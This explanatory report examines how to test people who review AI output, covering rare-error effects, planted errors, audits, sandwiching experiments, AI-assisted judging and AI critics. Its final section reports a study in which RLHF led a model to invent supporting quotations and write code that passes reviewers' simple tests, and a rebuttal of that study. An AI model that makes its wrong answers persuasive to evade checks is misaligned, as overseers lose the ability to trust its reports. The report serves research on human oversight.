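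The same correlation looks more useful if an employer wants to screen out the weakest candidates. The National Research Council gives an invented example of 400 employees whose test scores correlate .40 with their performance. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. A test with modest validity can therefore be good at identifying people who need more training, even if it is poor at ranking those in the middle.

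Group differences in scores also affect who passes. Sackett and colleagues report that White test-takers score higher than Black test-takers by an average of .67 standard deviations on work samples, .54 on job-knowledge tests and .39 on SJTs with "should" questions. With gaps of this size, if half of White candidates passed each test, about 25% of Black candidates would pass the work sample, 29% the job-knowledge test and 35% the SJT. The comparison is rough because the job-knowledge figure comes from current employees, and the gap among applicants may be different.

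### Face-recognition ability and agreement with AI

When police or other organisations use facial recognition, the software typically proposes a match and a person reviews it. Dobolyi and colleagues (2026) gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared human judgments with those of six algorithms. People with higher scores were much more likely to see similarities between faces the way the algorithms did, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Dobolyi concludes that organisations need to measure how good each person is at the task, just as they would for an AI model.

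The test measures skill at recognising faces, not knowledge of how the algorithms work, so it is closer to a sample of the job than an AI-literacy quiz would be. People also differ widely in this skill, which is a good reason not to assume that every human reviewer will improve on the system.

But a reviewer can agree with an algorithm often and still miss its errors. Suppose an algorithm judges 95 of 100 pairs of faces correctly. A reviewer who accepts every verdict agrees with it 100 times and catches no errors, while a perfect reviewer agrees 95 times and catches all five. An employer who used agreement as the criterion would rate the first reviewer higher. High scorers may agree with the algorithms because both are usually right. They may also be better at spotting an algorithm's errors, but to find out, researchers would have to look separately at the cases the algorithm got wrong.

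### The missing validation study

The most useful evidence would come from a study that gave the same reviewers all three kinds of test and then recorded which errors they caught at work. The military project is a good model for such a study, but research on AI reviewers seems to have no equivalent. Jin and colleagues compared a knowledge test with performance on a chatbot-assisted task, and Dissanayake and colleagues compared programmers' self-described skill with the defects they fixed, but neither study tracked people in their ordinary work.

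Such a study could start with reviewers who are about to begin the same job. Each would take an AI-literacy test, a test of job knowledge, an SJT with "should" questions, and a work sample that includes both flawed and correct outputs. Keeping the two knowledge tests separate would show whether knowing about AI or about financial reporting is more useful. A short reasoning test would help show whether the other tests predict anything beyond general ability. The researchers should vary the order of the tests, since a reviewer who has just found a wrong reporting period in the work sample may do better on a quiz question about it.

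The employer should not use the scores to decide whom to hire or keep during the study. This would avoid most of the range restriction that makes the existing estimates hard to compare. Neither the reviewers' supervisors nor anyone who establishes which errors the reviewers missed should see the scores. Otherwise, the results could be as misleading as the average of .69 in the contaminated work-sample studies.

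The researchers would record each reviewer's catches and false alarms over about six months as the criterion. Reviewers' records include only the errors they found, so independent experts would have to recheck a random sample of the outputs the reviewers accepted. Supervisors' ratings would also be worth collecting, but only to see how well they match the recorded catches.

Rare errors would make this criterion unreliable. Suppose reviewers' true catch rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each reviewer encounters only ten errors in six months, their observed catch rates have a reliability of about .51, and a true correlation of .40 with a test would appear as about .29. With 40 errors per reviewer, the reliability rises to about .81 and the observed correlation to .36. The researchers could reach 40 by planting errors in the ordinary work, provided that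 someone removed any that the reviewers missed before the output reached a client.

The number of reviewers the study needs depends on how large a difference it is meant to detect. Suppose two of the tests correlate .45 with each other, like the Army's written and hands-on tests. The study would need about 1,500 reviewers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing observed validities of .33 and .40. About 190 would be enough to distinguish .20 from .40, which might be the validities of an AI-literacy quiz and a good work sample. A large bank or a group of hospitals could probably find that many people.

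## Whether test performance carries over to daily work

Candidates taking a work-sample test know that someone will score their review of every brief, and they can guess that several briefs are wrong. In daily work, nobody rechecks most of what a reviewer accepts, and perhaps one brief in a hundred contains an error. Both differences can make the catch rate higher on the test than at work.

### What people can do and what they usually do

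Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, the best that people can do for a short time, from typical performance, what they do day to day. A work-sample test meets all three conditions that Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, say produce maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to stay focused.

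The distinction became important in personnel psychology after Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) studied supermarket cashiers. They found that the cashiers' speed and accuracy in short timed sessions were only weakly related to their speed and accuracy over ordinary shifts.

Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled the later studies and estimated a correlation of .42. If typical and maximum performance both follow a bell curve, about 64% of the people in the top half on one are also in the top half on the other. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study, so .42 is only a rough estimate for people who review AI output. It may also be too low. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, complain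 that many field studies measured the two at different times or on different tasks. Such mismatches lower the correlation even if people work equally hard throughout.

The usual explanation for the gap is effort. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, 138 students spent an hour and a half looking up prices on two computer retailers' websites. They had to distinguish products whose names differed by a single letter, which is fairly close to checking figures against a filing. Eight other volunteers quit early because they found the task too boring or strenuous. The students tried harder when the conditions called for maximum performance. Their knowledge and skill then predicted their results better than under ordinary conditions, and differences in effort mattered less.

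Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern among MBA students, whose classmates rated their teamwork over a term and during an intense five-day period. Ability and motivation both predicted teamwork over the term, but only ability predicted it during the five days. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) covered 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, and found that general mental ability was related to maximum but not typical performance.

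For an employer, a bad result on a work-sample test is therefore more informative than a good one. Someone who tries hard and still can't find the wrong reporting period is unlikely to find it on a busy afternoon, but a person who finds it during the test might not even open the filing when nobody is scoring.

### Errors that rarely occur

People also miss more when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping objects on a screen, a task modelled on X-rays of luggage. They varied how often a tool was present:

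| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people gave up searching sooner. This usually cost them nothing, because nearly every image was empty.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many of these misses were slips of the hand, because people who press "no" hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it again just as they see the target. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. Reviewers can usually make similar corrections by reopening a brief they have just approved.

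Later experiments showed that hasty responses explain only part of the effect. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to response bias. People needed more evidence before they said a target was present, but their sensitivity did not fall. Several attempts to shift the threshold back failed, but interrupting the search with short bursts of practice, with frequent targets and full feedback, worked.

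The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the session also differed from clinical work in other ways, such as the radiologists knowing it was a study. Tests of whether people catch AI errors face the same combination of differences, so the study still gives a sense of how large the total gap between test and daily performance can be.

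The results for images may not apply unchanged to documents, because a glance at an X-ray takes seconds, while a reviewer may spend ten minutes on a brief and follow a checklist. Checking less can also be a deliberate decision. Lijo told an AI reviewer the drafter's true error rate and let it decide how many figures to look up. It checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews when the error rate was 2%, and checked every line when the rate was 10% or higher. Skipping a full check at 2% was reasonable under its instructions, because the check took 27 minutes and later repairs to an unchecked draft would take 12 minutes on average. An experienced reviewer who has found two errors in 200 briefs might reason the same way.

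### How far a half-flawed test can overstate catches

Suppose a certifying body tests reviewers on a set of briefs, half of them flawed, and they catch 93% of the flawed ones, a rate taken from Wolfe's experiment. Their employer then gives them 10,000 briefs, of which 100 are flawed. Based on the test, we would expect them to miss 7. If they instead miss 30%, as people in the experiment did when tools were rare, 30 flawed briefs will get through, more than four times as many.

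Signal detection theory shows that a gap like this can arise without any loss of skill or care. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and a share *p* of briefs is flawed, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − *p*) / (*k p*)] / d′

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and who always uses the best threshold:

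| Briefs that are flawed | Best threshold (c) | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.41 | 99% | 64% |
| 10% | −0.38 | 92% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.75 | 62% | 3% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When half the briefs are flawed, flagging anything slightly odd makes sense. When 1% are flawed, the same policy would give colleagues too many false alarms, so the reviewer lets more doubtful cases pass. Although the 99% is accurate for the test, a certificate that reported it would mislead readers about how the reviewer performs on the job.

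People probably shift their thresholds less than this ideal reviewer does. In Wolfe's experiment, the catch rate fell by 23 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates, compared with 37 for the ideal reviewer. A tester can reduce the problem by reporting d′ and the catch rate it implies at the job's error rate, instead of the catch rate on the test. This helps only if d′ carries over to the job. A reviewer who stops opening the filing because the last 90 briefs were fine loses sensitivity as well as shifting their threshold, and that loss can't be calculated from the test score.

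### A heart-sound AI that got worse

An AI system's error rate can also change while people are using it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants were described as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

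Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Random guessing would have caught 50%. In the first block, the AI made one error in ten answers, so participants were less accurate than the AI alone. They rejected about 21% of its correct answers if everyone caught the error, and about 10% if nobody did.

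Few of the 48 people realised that the system had deteriorated. Six mentioned it unprompted afterwards, and when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Recognising that a system has broken down is evidently different from rejecting a wrong answer, and a test that scores single items measures only whether people can reject wrong answers.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and often recommend it to prevent overreliance on AI. It didn't help here, and in the last block people who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. Their first answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell. The AI was wrong every time in the last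 block, so anyone who changed an answer to agree with it gave up a correct one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people came to question their own judgment before they questioned the AI.

The experiment doesn't test rare errors, because after the first block the AI was wrong at least 40% of the time. The blocks always came in the same order, and few real systems fail this fast. Experience made no detectable difference, but a sample of 48 could easily be too small to show one. The result still limits what an employer can infer from a test score, because people who did reasonably well with a system that was right 90% of the time did much worse in the same sitting when the system was less accurate.

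### Mammography test sets

Radiologists offer the closest evidence on whether scores from a set of known cases match results at work, because health services record both. In Britain, people who read screening mammograms take part in PERFORMS, which tests them on sets of 60 difficult cases. Australia's BREAST programme also uses sets of 60, typically with 20 cancers, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer in ordinary screening.

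Chen, James and colleagues (2021) compared PERFORMS results with readers' records in the national screening programme and found that readers who did worse on the test sets also tended to do worse in the programme. In Australia, Soh and colleagues concluded in *Screening mammography: test set data can reasonably describe actual clinical reporting* (2013) that test results matched clinical performance reasonably well. Two years later they made the narrower claim that certain test-set measures correlated well with clinical audits, which leaves open the possibility that other measures did not.

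In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms that they had originally interpreted in the clinic. The radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and differed less from one another there. This seems to contradict the finding by Evans and colleagues that radiologists missed more cancers in live work. One possible explanation is that Gur's comparison covered overall performance and not just missed cancers. Another is that only mistakes in the clinic can harm patients. People may not do their best on a test with nothing at stake, so their score isn't always an upper limit on how well they perform at work.

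Clinical records are also a noisy measure of a reader's skill. A British reader who interprets 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 40 cancers, at a rate of about 8 per 1,000. Some of the cancers a reader misses are found only when the woman develops symptoms before her next screening, which may be three years later. Chance alone would therefore keep the correlation between test scores and clinical performance well below 1, even if the test were perfect.

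The radiology results support using a set of known cases to identify readers who need help. They give much less support for printing a catch rate on a certificate, because the correlation between rankings would be the same even if everyone caught 18 percentage points fewer errors at work than on the test. Test scores may also carry over less well for reviewers of AI output than for radiologists, because an AI system's errors can change with its next update, while radiologists are tested on the same kind of image they read every day, with the same diseases to find.

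### Four ways to measure catches

A tester who wants to know about daily work can make the test more like the job, or collect the evidence on the job.

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced test, half of the items flawed | Whether the person can find the errors | People try harder and expect errors | A day or two of testing |
| Announced test at the job's error rate | Whether the person still finds errors when they are rare | People still know that it is a test | Weeks of testing |
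| Unannounced planted errors in live work | Whether the person finds errors on an ordinary day | Planted errors may not resemble natural ones | Trust, staff time and the risk that one escapes |
| Random audits of accepted outputs | Which natural errors got through | Too few errors to judge one person | Many hours of expert checking |

Lowering the error rate in an announced test quickly becomes impractical. At 1%, a test with 20 flawed briefs needs 2,000 briefs, which would take 333 hours at ten minutes each. Replacing the briefs with single paragraphs that take a minute each would still require 33 hours. At 10%, the test needs only 200 full-length briefs, or 33 hours, and in Wolfe's experiment the miss rate at 10% was already more than twice the rate at 50%. Testers who choose a 10% rate should place the errors far apart, since the coding study suggested that people are more careful for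 a short while after seeing a failure. They should also not tell candidates how many errors to expect.

### Planting errors in live work

The alternative is to plant errors among a reviewer's ordinary assignments, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into scans of real bags. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a response to the heart-sound experiment, the consultant Neely (2026) recommends this to any executive who relies on human review. He also recommends that firms set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

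If a reviewer handles 60 briefs a week and 1% are flawed, six months of work includes 1,560 briefs with about 16 natural errors. Planting one error a week adds 26 and raises the error rate to about 2.7%, still low enough for errors to feel rare. If the reviewer catches 18 of the 26, the catch rate is 69%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 84%. This estimate is no more precise than one from an announced test of the same size, but it describes behaviour at work. The tester doesn't need to plant correct briefs, because the ordinary work supplies more than enough to estimate the false alarm rate.

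The most serious risk is that a planted error reaches a client. A firm that tests 50 reviewers this way plants 1,300 errors in six months. If reviewers miss 30%, they approve 390 of them, and the firm has to intercept every one. A system that intercepts 99% would still send out about four false figures. Adding a complete dummy brief, addressed to no real client, is safer than altering a real one. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they added extra cases to the radiologists' work instead of changing anyone's images. A dummy sent out by mistake does no harm because it goes to an unused mailbox, but it has to look like a genuine assignment in every other respect.

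Planted errors also waste effort. Each takes time to correct, and a conscientious reviewer may also search earlier briefs for the same fault or report it to the AI's developer. The firm should therefore reveal a planted error as soon as the reviewer has finished with the brief. Prompt feedback might also help the reviewer, since feedback was part of the practice that kept people's thresholds steady in the search experiments. But each disclosure may leave the reviewer more alert for the next few briefs, so the next planted error shouldn't follow too soon.

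Reviewers who discover a secret test may reasonably resent it, especially if the results affect their pay. They may also start to treat every oddity as a trick, or share the planted errors with colleagues. A firm can avoid most of the deception by telling everyone that it plants errors, how often, and how it uses the results, without saying when each error will appear. Reviewers will then be somewhat more careful. This makes the test a less accurate measure of how they would work without planted errors, but they no longer work under those conditions, and the firm presumably prefers the extra care.

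### Auditing what reviewers accepted

An audit involves no deception. An expert rechecks a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, and any errors the expert finds occurred naturally. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's related proposal that experts spot-check or audit random samples of medical AI's work over time. Price wants to check the AI systems, but where people review an AI's output, the same sample could be used to check both the AI and its reviewers.

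To estimate a catch rate, the auditor combines the reviewer's confirmed catches, *C*, with the number of missed errors found in the audit, *M*, and the share of accepted outputs audited, *f*:

estimated catch rate = *C* / (*C* + *M*/*f*)

A reviewer who encounters 16 natural errors in six months, catching 11 and missing 5, has a true catch rate of 69%. Auditing a tenth of the accepted briefs takes about 25 hours and has a 59% chance of finding none of the five missed errors, which would make the estimated catch rate 100%. If the audit finds one, the estimate drops to 11/21, or 52%. Neither estimate is useful for judging this reviewer.

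Audits work much better for a whole team. With 50 such reviewers, the same audit would take about 1,250 expert hours, find around 25 missed errors, and could estimate the team's catch rate to within about eight percentage points. By Lijo's formula for perfect scores, an auditor needs about 300 audits without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs contain one, and about 1,000 to show the same for 0.3%. An auditor can save time by sampling more of the briefs that are likely to contain errors, such as those based on interim reports, and giving them proportionally less weight in the estimate. The firm can also compare the team's audited catch rate with its catch rate for planted errors, to check that the planted errors are not too easy to catch.

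An auditor is also a reviewer, however, and errors are even rarer in the work an auditor checks. If reviewers remove 70% of the errors from work in which 1% was flawed, about 0.3% of what remains is flawed. An auditor who misses a third of those errors will make every reviewer look better than they are. The remedy is to plant known errors in the auditor's sample and use the auditor's catch rate on them to correct the estimate of reviewers' performance. Planted errors that the auditor misses do no harm, because nothing in that sample goes to a client.

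## Testing reviewers on work they could not do themselves

A reviewer of financial briefs can check them against the filing, but a non-surgeon judging an AI system's advice on a surgical complication may have no such document. Testers need to know the right answer to score a reviewer, but oversight matters most where neither the tester nor anyone else present knows it.

Researchers get around this by staging the situation. They choose tasks that experts can judge, and then test people who are not experts.

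### The sandwiching design

Cotra proposed this design in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", and Anthropic's researchers built their 2022 experiment on it. The AI system's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts understand the task but can't do it reliably. The AI has more of the necessary knowledge but doesn't reliably use it well. The experts can judge the work but take no part until the end.

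For example, a group of people without medical training might try to get only sound medical advice from a language model. They can question the model however they like but cannot ask a clinician or consult a medical textbook. They must decide for themselves when the advice is good enough, and clinicians then score the result.

Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who lacks the time or the software knowledge to check an AI system's output. The researchers measure an oversight method by how close the results under this user's supervision come to those under an expert's.

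Anthropic's experiment simplified the full design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. One set of questions came from exams, some at professional level. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each question. The results cover four participants per set, who could question an AI chatbot however they liked.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
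|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90% | 94% |

These gains came under favorable conditions. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. The researchers also left out one person from each set who did far better than the others without help, since that person hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants were also overconfident. On exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

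### Deferring when in doubt

*Confirmation bias* reanalyses the transcripts and suggests a less impressive explanation for the exam result. Participants may have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the AI's answer if they didn't. If cross-examining the chatbot had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have led to more right answers, but participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they didn't consult the chatbot at all. Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, so these figures don't show that the conversations did any harm.

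A rough calculation gives the score this strategy could produce. If people guessed among four options when they didn't know an answer, a score of 57% means they knew about 43% of the answers. The AI also got 57% right when asked directly. Someone who answered the 43% they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest would get 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 76%. The participants got 75%. The calculation assumes the AI did equally well on the questions people knew and the ones they didn't. For the story questions, it gives 72%, below the actual 77%, so the conversations may have helped more there. The reanalysis also found no link between long conversations and wrong answers on the stories.

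People who follow this strategy catch an AI's errors only on questions they could have answered themselves. Suppose the AI improves until it answers 95% of a new set of questions correctly, while the person can answer only 5% of them. Together they will get about 95% right, which looks excellent, but the person will catch only 5% of the AI's errors.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

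The researchers then ran two experiments of their own, with two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. In the smaller one, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with an AI system. The AI alone got 75% right, and people with its help got 69%. Another group, who also saw the AI's best arguments for both options, got 73%, which was not detectably different from the AI alone.

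The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

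People with the list got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. Someone who accepted every answer would have got 75%.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative. But many participants treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

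Reviewers can reasonably become more confident in an answer after searching for contradictions and finding none. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, because of misunderstandings, for 5% of right ones. A reviewer who starts out 75% confident should rise to 80% after finding nothing and drop to 33% after finding a contradiction. The reviewer's average confidence in wrong answers therefore falls from 75% to 66%. People who weigh evidence correctly can become more confident in some wrong answers, but their average confidence in wrong answers won't rise unless the evidence is unusually misleading.

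That exception may matter here, because GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve questions. Its suggested research questions were also mediocre. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Better guidance, or a more elaborate method such as a debate over several rounds, might help more. But the experiment shows that time and internet access aren't enough to make a non-expert an effective reviewer.

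### Two accuracies that an average combines

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, looked separately at the items an AI system got wrong. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from eight datasets, including factual questions, plans for household robots that might be unsafe, and transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. Three people judged each item without help, and three others judged it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. Each group's answer was the most common one among its three members.

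One kind of assistance used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to offer up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The other used Gemini 3 Flash to divide the task into smaller questions. The model filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest for them to answer.

Shi and colleagues define two conditional accuracies. In plain terms:

*q*₀ = the share of items people get right, among those the AI gets wrong

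*q*₁ = the share of items people get right, among those the AI gets right

If the AI is right on a share *a* of all items, people's overall accuracy is

*a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀

A rise in *q*₁ can therefore cancel out a fall in *q*₀, and that is roughly what happened. The published figures give these results, with the *q*₁ values calculated from the others:

| | Without help | With candidate answers | Without help | With smaller questions |
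|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI used for comparison | Sonnet | Sonnet | Gemini | Gemini |
| Items the AI got wrong (*q*₀) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Items the AI got right (*q*₁) | 76.3% | 83.6% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

When people were shown candidate answers, they got about 220 fewer items right among those Sonnet got wrong and about 190 more among those it got right, so their overall score fell by less than one percentage point. But an organisation that already has Sonnet's answers gains little from the extra 190, since Sonnet was right on those items, and it loses about 220 corrections that people had been making.

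The average would be even more misleading with a better AI. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of these items, partly because the researchers had chosen datasets that were hard for AI. If it had been wrong on only 5%, with the same *q*₀ and *q*₁, assistance would have *raised* overall accuracy from 74% to 80%, even though the share of the AI's errors that people corrected would still have fallen by almost half.

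The two accuracies roughly correspond to the catch rate and the false alarm rate, since 1 − *q*₁ is the share of the AI's right answers that people would have replaced with wrong ones. The match is not exact because, on items with several options, a person can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. If we treat them as the same, d′ falls from 0.38 to 0.16 with candidate answers but barely changes with smaller questions (0.41 to 0.45). The smaller questions may mostly have made people more willing to agree with the AI.

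### What the comparison can't settle

The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the assisted and unassisted groups may have differed in skill or effort. But a general difference in skill doesn't obviously explain the results, because it would normally push both accuracies in the same direction. Results for individuals also show the pattern. Averaged across the eight datasets, individuals' accuracy on items the AI got wrong was 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with smaller questions.

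"Wrong" also refers to the answer the AI gave on its own, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two of the datasets, the AI could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted people. On one of these, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26 points when they were given candidate answers, perhaps because the advice was worse than the AI's own answer.

In one case, Gemini had found the right answer but still gave people bad assistance. The question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fit two clues about other people. Gemini passed on smaller questions that contained pre-filled facts about other Danish film figures. Each of the three assisted people followed a different one and arrived at a different wrong director. Comparing people's answers only with Gemini's own answer would not show that the pre-filled facts caused the errors.

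The study also shows how easily unequal conditions can distort such a test. On one dataset, the unassisted group at first had about seven judgments per item and the assisted groups about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was until the researchers removed the extra judgments. On another dataset, assistance looked better than it was because the researchers' software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers, which people had typed in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers from people who worked with the smaller questions.

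### How assistance displaced people's own judgment

Offering alternatives did little to help people reject a wrong answer. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test of which reply a user had preferred. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet favoured, so either its reasons for the wrong answer must usually have been more convincing, or the wrong answer must have looked better to people too.

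An item about insider trading shows that reviewers' doubts don't always keep them from choosing a wrong answer. An AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. Reviewers had to decide whether the report was deceptive. The official answer was no, because the report disclosed the tips. All three unassisted people answered correctly. All three who saw Sonnet's candidates answered "yes", with lower confidence than the unassisted group. They apparently had doubts but followed the more persuasive explanation.

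On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. So people mostly reviewed a chain of answers that led to the AI's conclusion, rather than contributing their own knowledge.

The losses extended beyond trivia. People judged unsafe detailed robot plans correctly 89.7% of the time without assistance, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with smaller questions, but their accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance.

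People working without assistance were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the 3,957 items. Someone who always knew which to trust would therefore have reached 78% accuracy, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. An employer who chooses a second checker by overall accuracy could therefore choose the one that corrects fewer errors.

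However, it is hard to know when to trust the people. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the people and the AI averaged 0.3 points below always using whichever was more accurate.

### AI critics that point out bugs

Earlier evidence from OpenAI was more encouraging. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write comments on errors in code. Much of its training used bugs that contractors had planted in AI-written programs. The researchers asked the contractors to test each bug on an AI critic and make sure that the critic missed it at least once in three attempts.

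CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but were no more complete. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and added their own less often, so they mainly contributed by filtering out false alarms.

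Critics also found problems in work that a person had already approved. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", and asked people to recheck those it criticised. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" examples without a critique, they found such a problem in 6% of cases. The difference overstates how much critiques improve people's judgment, because CriticGPT had also selected which examples they saw. Some reviewers may also have accepted a bad criticism.

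A critic may be safer than an assistant that proposes answers, because a comment about line 12 gives the reviewer something specific to check. But the comment could also draw attention away from a bug on line 40. McAleese and colleagues didn't separately report how many of the bugs CriticGPT missed were found by people, so their results can't show whether its help made people less likely to find them.

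Later work has had mixed results, including two studies that Shi and colleagues summarise. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that dividing a task into smaller questions helped with factual work but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about, and nobody checked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Jain and colleagues (2026) found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. This form of assistance is promising because people still have to reach the conclusion themselves.

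### Errors that survive training

Reviewers face a further difficulty if developers trained the AI on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the AI to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Raters give lower ratings when they notice an error, so training discourages the errors they notice but not the ones they miss.

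Training an AI on human ratings can make its remaining errors harder to catch, even if the AI has no intent to deceive. Suppose an AI makes 100 obvious errors, of which raters catch 80%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. If each round of training removes exactly the errors that raters catch, the first round leaves 20 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share a reviewer catches | Errors missed |
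|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| After one round | 20 | 80 | 32% | 68 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 64 | 24% | 52 |

The catch rate has halved, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. Training still helps in this example, because fewer errors get through. But an employer who tested reviewers on the AI's old errors would wrongly expect them to catch half of the new ones. If training also makes the AI better at defending wrong answers, the number of missed errors could rise.

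*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment in which RLHF made a model's errors harder for people to catch. People judged the model's outputs before and after the training, with three minutes for a question about a long story and ten minutes for a program. After one version of the training, they accepted 65% of the wrong answers about stories, up from 41%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The model was hardly more accurate, but it had learned to invent or select supporting quotations and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

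The training had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that predicted ratings never saw the story. A system trained this way could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could only learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the effect disappeared.

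The researchers who tried to replicate Wen and colleagues' experiment repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does, but it is still useful to testers because the same kinds of reviewers missed many more errors once a model had learned to make its answers persuasive, whatever caused it to learn this.

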